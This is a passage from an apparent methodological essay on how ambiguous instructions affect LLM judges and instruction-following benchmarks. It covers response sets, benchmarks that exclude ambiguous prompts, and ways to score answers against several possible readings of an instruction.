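A more serious limitation is that the human response sets aren't real. The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues estimated what people would have said if they could have given more than one rating. They used a number β, the probability that someone who chose the negative rating would also have considered the positive one reasonable:

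share accepting the positive rating = share who chose it + β × share who chose the negative rating

If 60% of people call a summary fluent and β is 0.3, then 72% would accept "fluent" as a rating (60% + 0.3 × 40%). The researchers tried a range of values for β, based on how the judges behaved. On the fluency task, the judges' values ran from 0.1 to 0.53, so the models differ in how they settle unclear cases. Where people fall in that range is unknown. If β is below about 0.2, the best measure based on forced choice does nearly as well as response sets, though measures such as kappa still do worse.

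The practical test also assumes that the judge will give response sets once it is in use. On the fluency task, this matters even when β is zero and people's forced choices already contain everything they would accept. One version of KL divergence favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo, but choosing it over Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries by 28 percentage points. People's ratings can't have caused this, since their forced choices and response sets gave the same information, but the judges' ratings changed with the format. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard ask their judges for a single verdict, so the results may not carry over to them directly.

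None of the 11 tasks involves judging whether an answer followed an instruction, either. The argument still applies to instruction following, because a rater who recognises both readings of "Explain a belief" has the same problem as one who recognises two senses of "toxic". But the 31% figure doesn't predict how much an instruction-following benchmark would lose if its judge were chosen in the usual way.

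Guerdan and colleagues recommend specifying the task fully where possible and collecting response sets where it isn't. In their simulations, 100 paired ratings, in which a person gives both a forced choice and a response set, worked almost as well as collecting response sets for everything. Their advice for researchers who have only forced choices is less clear. In the main text of the early version, they recommend KL divergence as defined above and warn against reversing the roles of people and judge, but in an appendix caption they say the reversed version is the reliable one.

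### Tasks without a fixed standard

Indeterminacy in individual ratings is part of a broader problem that Zhou and Shbita call *ill-defined tasks*. The goals, constraints or criteria of these tasks are underspecified, ambiguous or subjective, so success can't be established by a fixed objective standard. They count all complex instruction following as ill-defined, which is too broad. One of their own examples is an IFEval prompt for a story that uses the letter "i" no more than twice. A program can check that limit, even if the story would be hard to write.

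An example that Zhou and Shbita take from ComplexBench, a benchmark that grades partly with a judge, shows how a rubric can hide a second reading. The instruction is to answer questions about "ancient Chinese classics" in at least 500 characters and to reply to questions about other books with "I am still learning about this question". The user then asks about four famous novels, including *Dream of the Red Chamber*. They point out that if the model gives the fixed reply, the scoring can't show whether it lacked knowledge or failed to follow the instruction.

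A third possibility is that a model decides the question isn't about ancient books, since *Dream of the Red Chamber* dates from the 18th century, and gives exactly the reply that the instruction requires. Most readers would probably consider this pedantic, since the novel is a Chinese classic. The rubric's first question is whether the model recognised that the user was asking about ancient classics, and the other five questions depend on it. A model that takes "ancient" strictly therefore fails that first question and gets the same score as a model that ignored the instruction.

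In Zhou and Shbita's second case, models turn written descriptions into sequence diagrams, which show the order of messages between parts of a software system. One description says that the system should return "an appropriate error" if a file is too large or the user is unauthorised. Several error messages would be appropriate, and the diagram could show them in more than one way. Zhou and Shbita had two judges score the diagrams separately on qualities such as syntax, logic and completeness. Changing the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's logic score from 67.71 to 80.58 and Granite 3.3 8B's from 58.90 to 73.90, but the overall scores fell.

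They use this to argue for separate scores, and the results support this, since the overall score alone would have hidden a large improvement. But separate scores don't show which reading of a description a judge used. The overall score also averages the two judges, so if one accepted a diagram and the other rejected it because they understood "appropriate" differently, the diagram would appear mediocre.

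### Prompts and labels that benchmarks leave out

Many benchmark makers avoid ambiguous cases instead of deciding how to grade them. Arena-Hard's filter favours prompts that a model has labelled unambiguous, and AdvancedIF's annotators avoided prompts with unclear intentions. RubricEval discarded cases on which its two arbiter models disagreed, and RuVerBench removed criteria that its makers considered ambiguous or impossible to verify.

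Removing ambiguous prompts makes sense if the aim is to test how well models carry out clear instructions, but it can change which model ranks first. Suppose a benchmark has 80 clear prompts and 20 ambiguous ones, and the people who wrote them judge the answers. One model satisfies the writers on 90% of the clear prompts and 40% of the ambiguous ones, or 80% overall. Another satisfies them on 85% and 80%, or 84% overall. Without the ambiguous prompts, the first model leads by 90% to 85%, although the second is better at working out what people want when their prompts are ambiguous.

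Discarding disputed labels, by contrast, changes the test of the judge but not the benchmark. A majority vote can hide disagreement without discarding anything. If 51 people consider a definition of "belief" acceptable and 49 don't, the label is "yes", just as it would be if all 100 agreed. A judge that answers "no" is marked wrong in both cases, though in the first it agrees with almost half the people.

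A benchmark maker who removes ambiguous instructions could at least publish them separately, stating how many were removed and why. Other researchers could then use them to test how models and judges handle ambiguity.

### What each remedy measures an answer against

Several remedies keep the ambiguous prompts. They differ in which reading they put in the reference position, and so in how they would treat the definition of "belief":

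| Remedy | The answer is measured against | A definition of "belief" |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the writer | What the writer says they meant | Fails if the writer wanted a particular belief |
| Record the reading with the prompt | What the writer wrote down beforehand | Fails if the note says "choose one belief" |
| Accept a set of readings | Any reading on the list | Passes if the list includes definitions |
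| Credit a clarifying question | The writer's reply to the question | May lose to an answer that asks first |
| Report the spread across judges | Each judge's own reading | Passes with some judges and perhaps not with others |

Asking the writer comes closest to finding out what an instruction meant, but it requires the writer to be available. Macocco and colleagues could do this because they wrote the prompts. Their result is evidence that a writer's verdict can differ systematically from a judge's, even when both use the same scoring instructions. Writers may also change their minds about what they wanted after reading the answers, as participants in the EvalGen study changed their criteria.

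Writing down the intended reading beforehand avoids that problem, but the benchmark maker has to decide who sees the note. If only the judge sees a note such as "choose one belief and explain it", the tested model can lose points for guessing wrong, even though it had no way to know the intended reading. If the tested model also sees the note, the prompt is no longer ambiguous, and the benchmark measures only whether the model can carry out the clearer request. Showing the note only to the judge is fair when a careful reader could work out the intended reading from the prompt or the earlier conversation. AdvancedIF's rubrics are close to such notes, but they cover only prompts that were meant to be clear.

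Accepting a set of readings spares the model from having to guess, but someone still has to choose the set and decide how to combine the results. If s(r) is an answer's score on reading r, and p(r) is the share of people who would mean r by the instruction, there are at least three ways to do so:

- any reading: the highest s(r)
- every reading: the lowest s(r)
- expected score: Σ p(r) × s(r)

How the two rubrics for "like I'm five" are combined affects which answer wins. The plain explanation scored 75% on the adult's rubric and 50% on the five-year-old's, and the toy-car story would score 25% and 75%. If an answer only has to satisfy one reading, its higher score counts, and the two answers tie at 75%. If it has to satisfy both, its lower score counts, and the plain explanation wins by 50% to 25%. If 80% of people who use the phrase want the adult version, the expected scores are 70% for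 the plain explanation and 35% for the story. The plain explanation has the higher expected score as long as more than a third of people do.

The expected score is probably the best choice for a model that must answer many people without knowing anything about them, but it requires an estimate of p(r). Response sets show which verdicts people find reasonable, but they don't provide that estimate, because a person can accept both readings while thinking that one is far more common. The rule that accepts any reading is simpler but easier to exploit, since each added reading gives a careless answer another chance to pass.

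A judge that gives credit for a clarifying question leaves the choice of reading to the instruction's writer, who can say what they meant before the model answers. Whether asking is better than guessing depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong and how much trouble a wrong guess and a question would each cause. If a wrong guess wastes ten minutes of the writer's time and answering a question takes two, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong guess is above 20%. For a short explanation of a belief, a wrong guess wastes a few seconds, and the writer might well find a question annoying.

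Arena-Hard's judge prompt and one of RubricBench's human rubrics reward clarifying questions, but neither benchmark has anyone answer them. A fuller test would give the writer's recorded intention to a person or a model acting as the user, let them reply to the question, and grade the final answer. This would also show whether the question was useful, which is hard for a judge to tell if it has identified only one reading of the instruction.

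Reporting the spread across judges is the easiest remedy because it needs no people. Zhou and Shbita recommend publishing the agreement between judges and confidence intervals for the scores, along with the exact judge prompt, model version and settings. Some of the spread is unrelated to ambiguity. Zhou and Shbita found that ComplexBench scores varied by up to 2% when the same judge graded the same answers with different random seeds, and by 2% to 4% between the English and Chinese versions of the prompts. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) also measured how inconsistent judges are with themselves across several kinds of text generation. Benchmark developers should therefore run each judge more than once, so that readers can compare the differences between judges with the differences between runs.

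Even a difference between judges that persists across runs may only mean that one is stricter. To test whether they read the instruction differently, a researcher could have them grade the same answer under two clearer instructions, "Explain what a belief is" and "Choose a belief and explain it". If the judges agree under both, they probably read the original instruction differently. If they still disagree, a difference in strictness is more likely.

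A small spread doesn't rule out a reading that all the judges share and the writer rejects.
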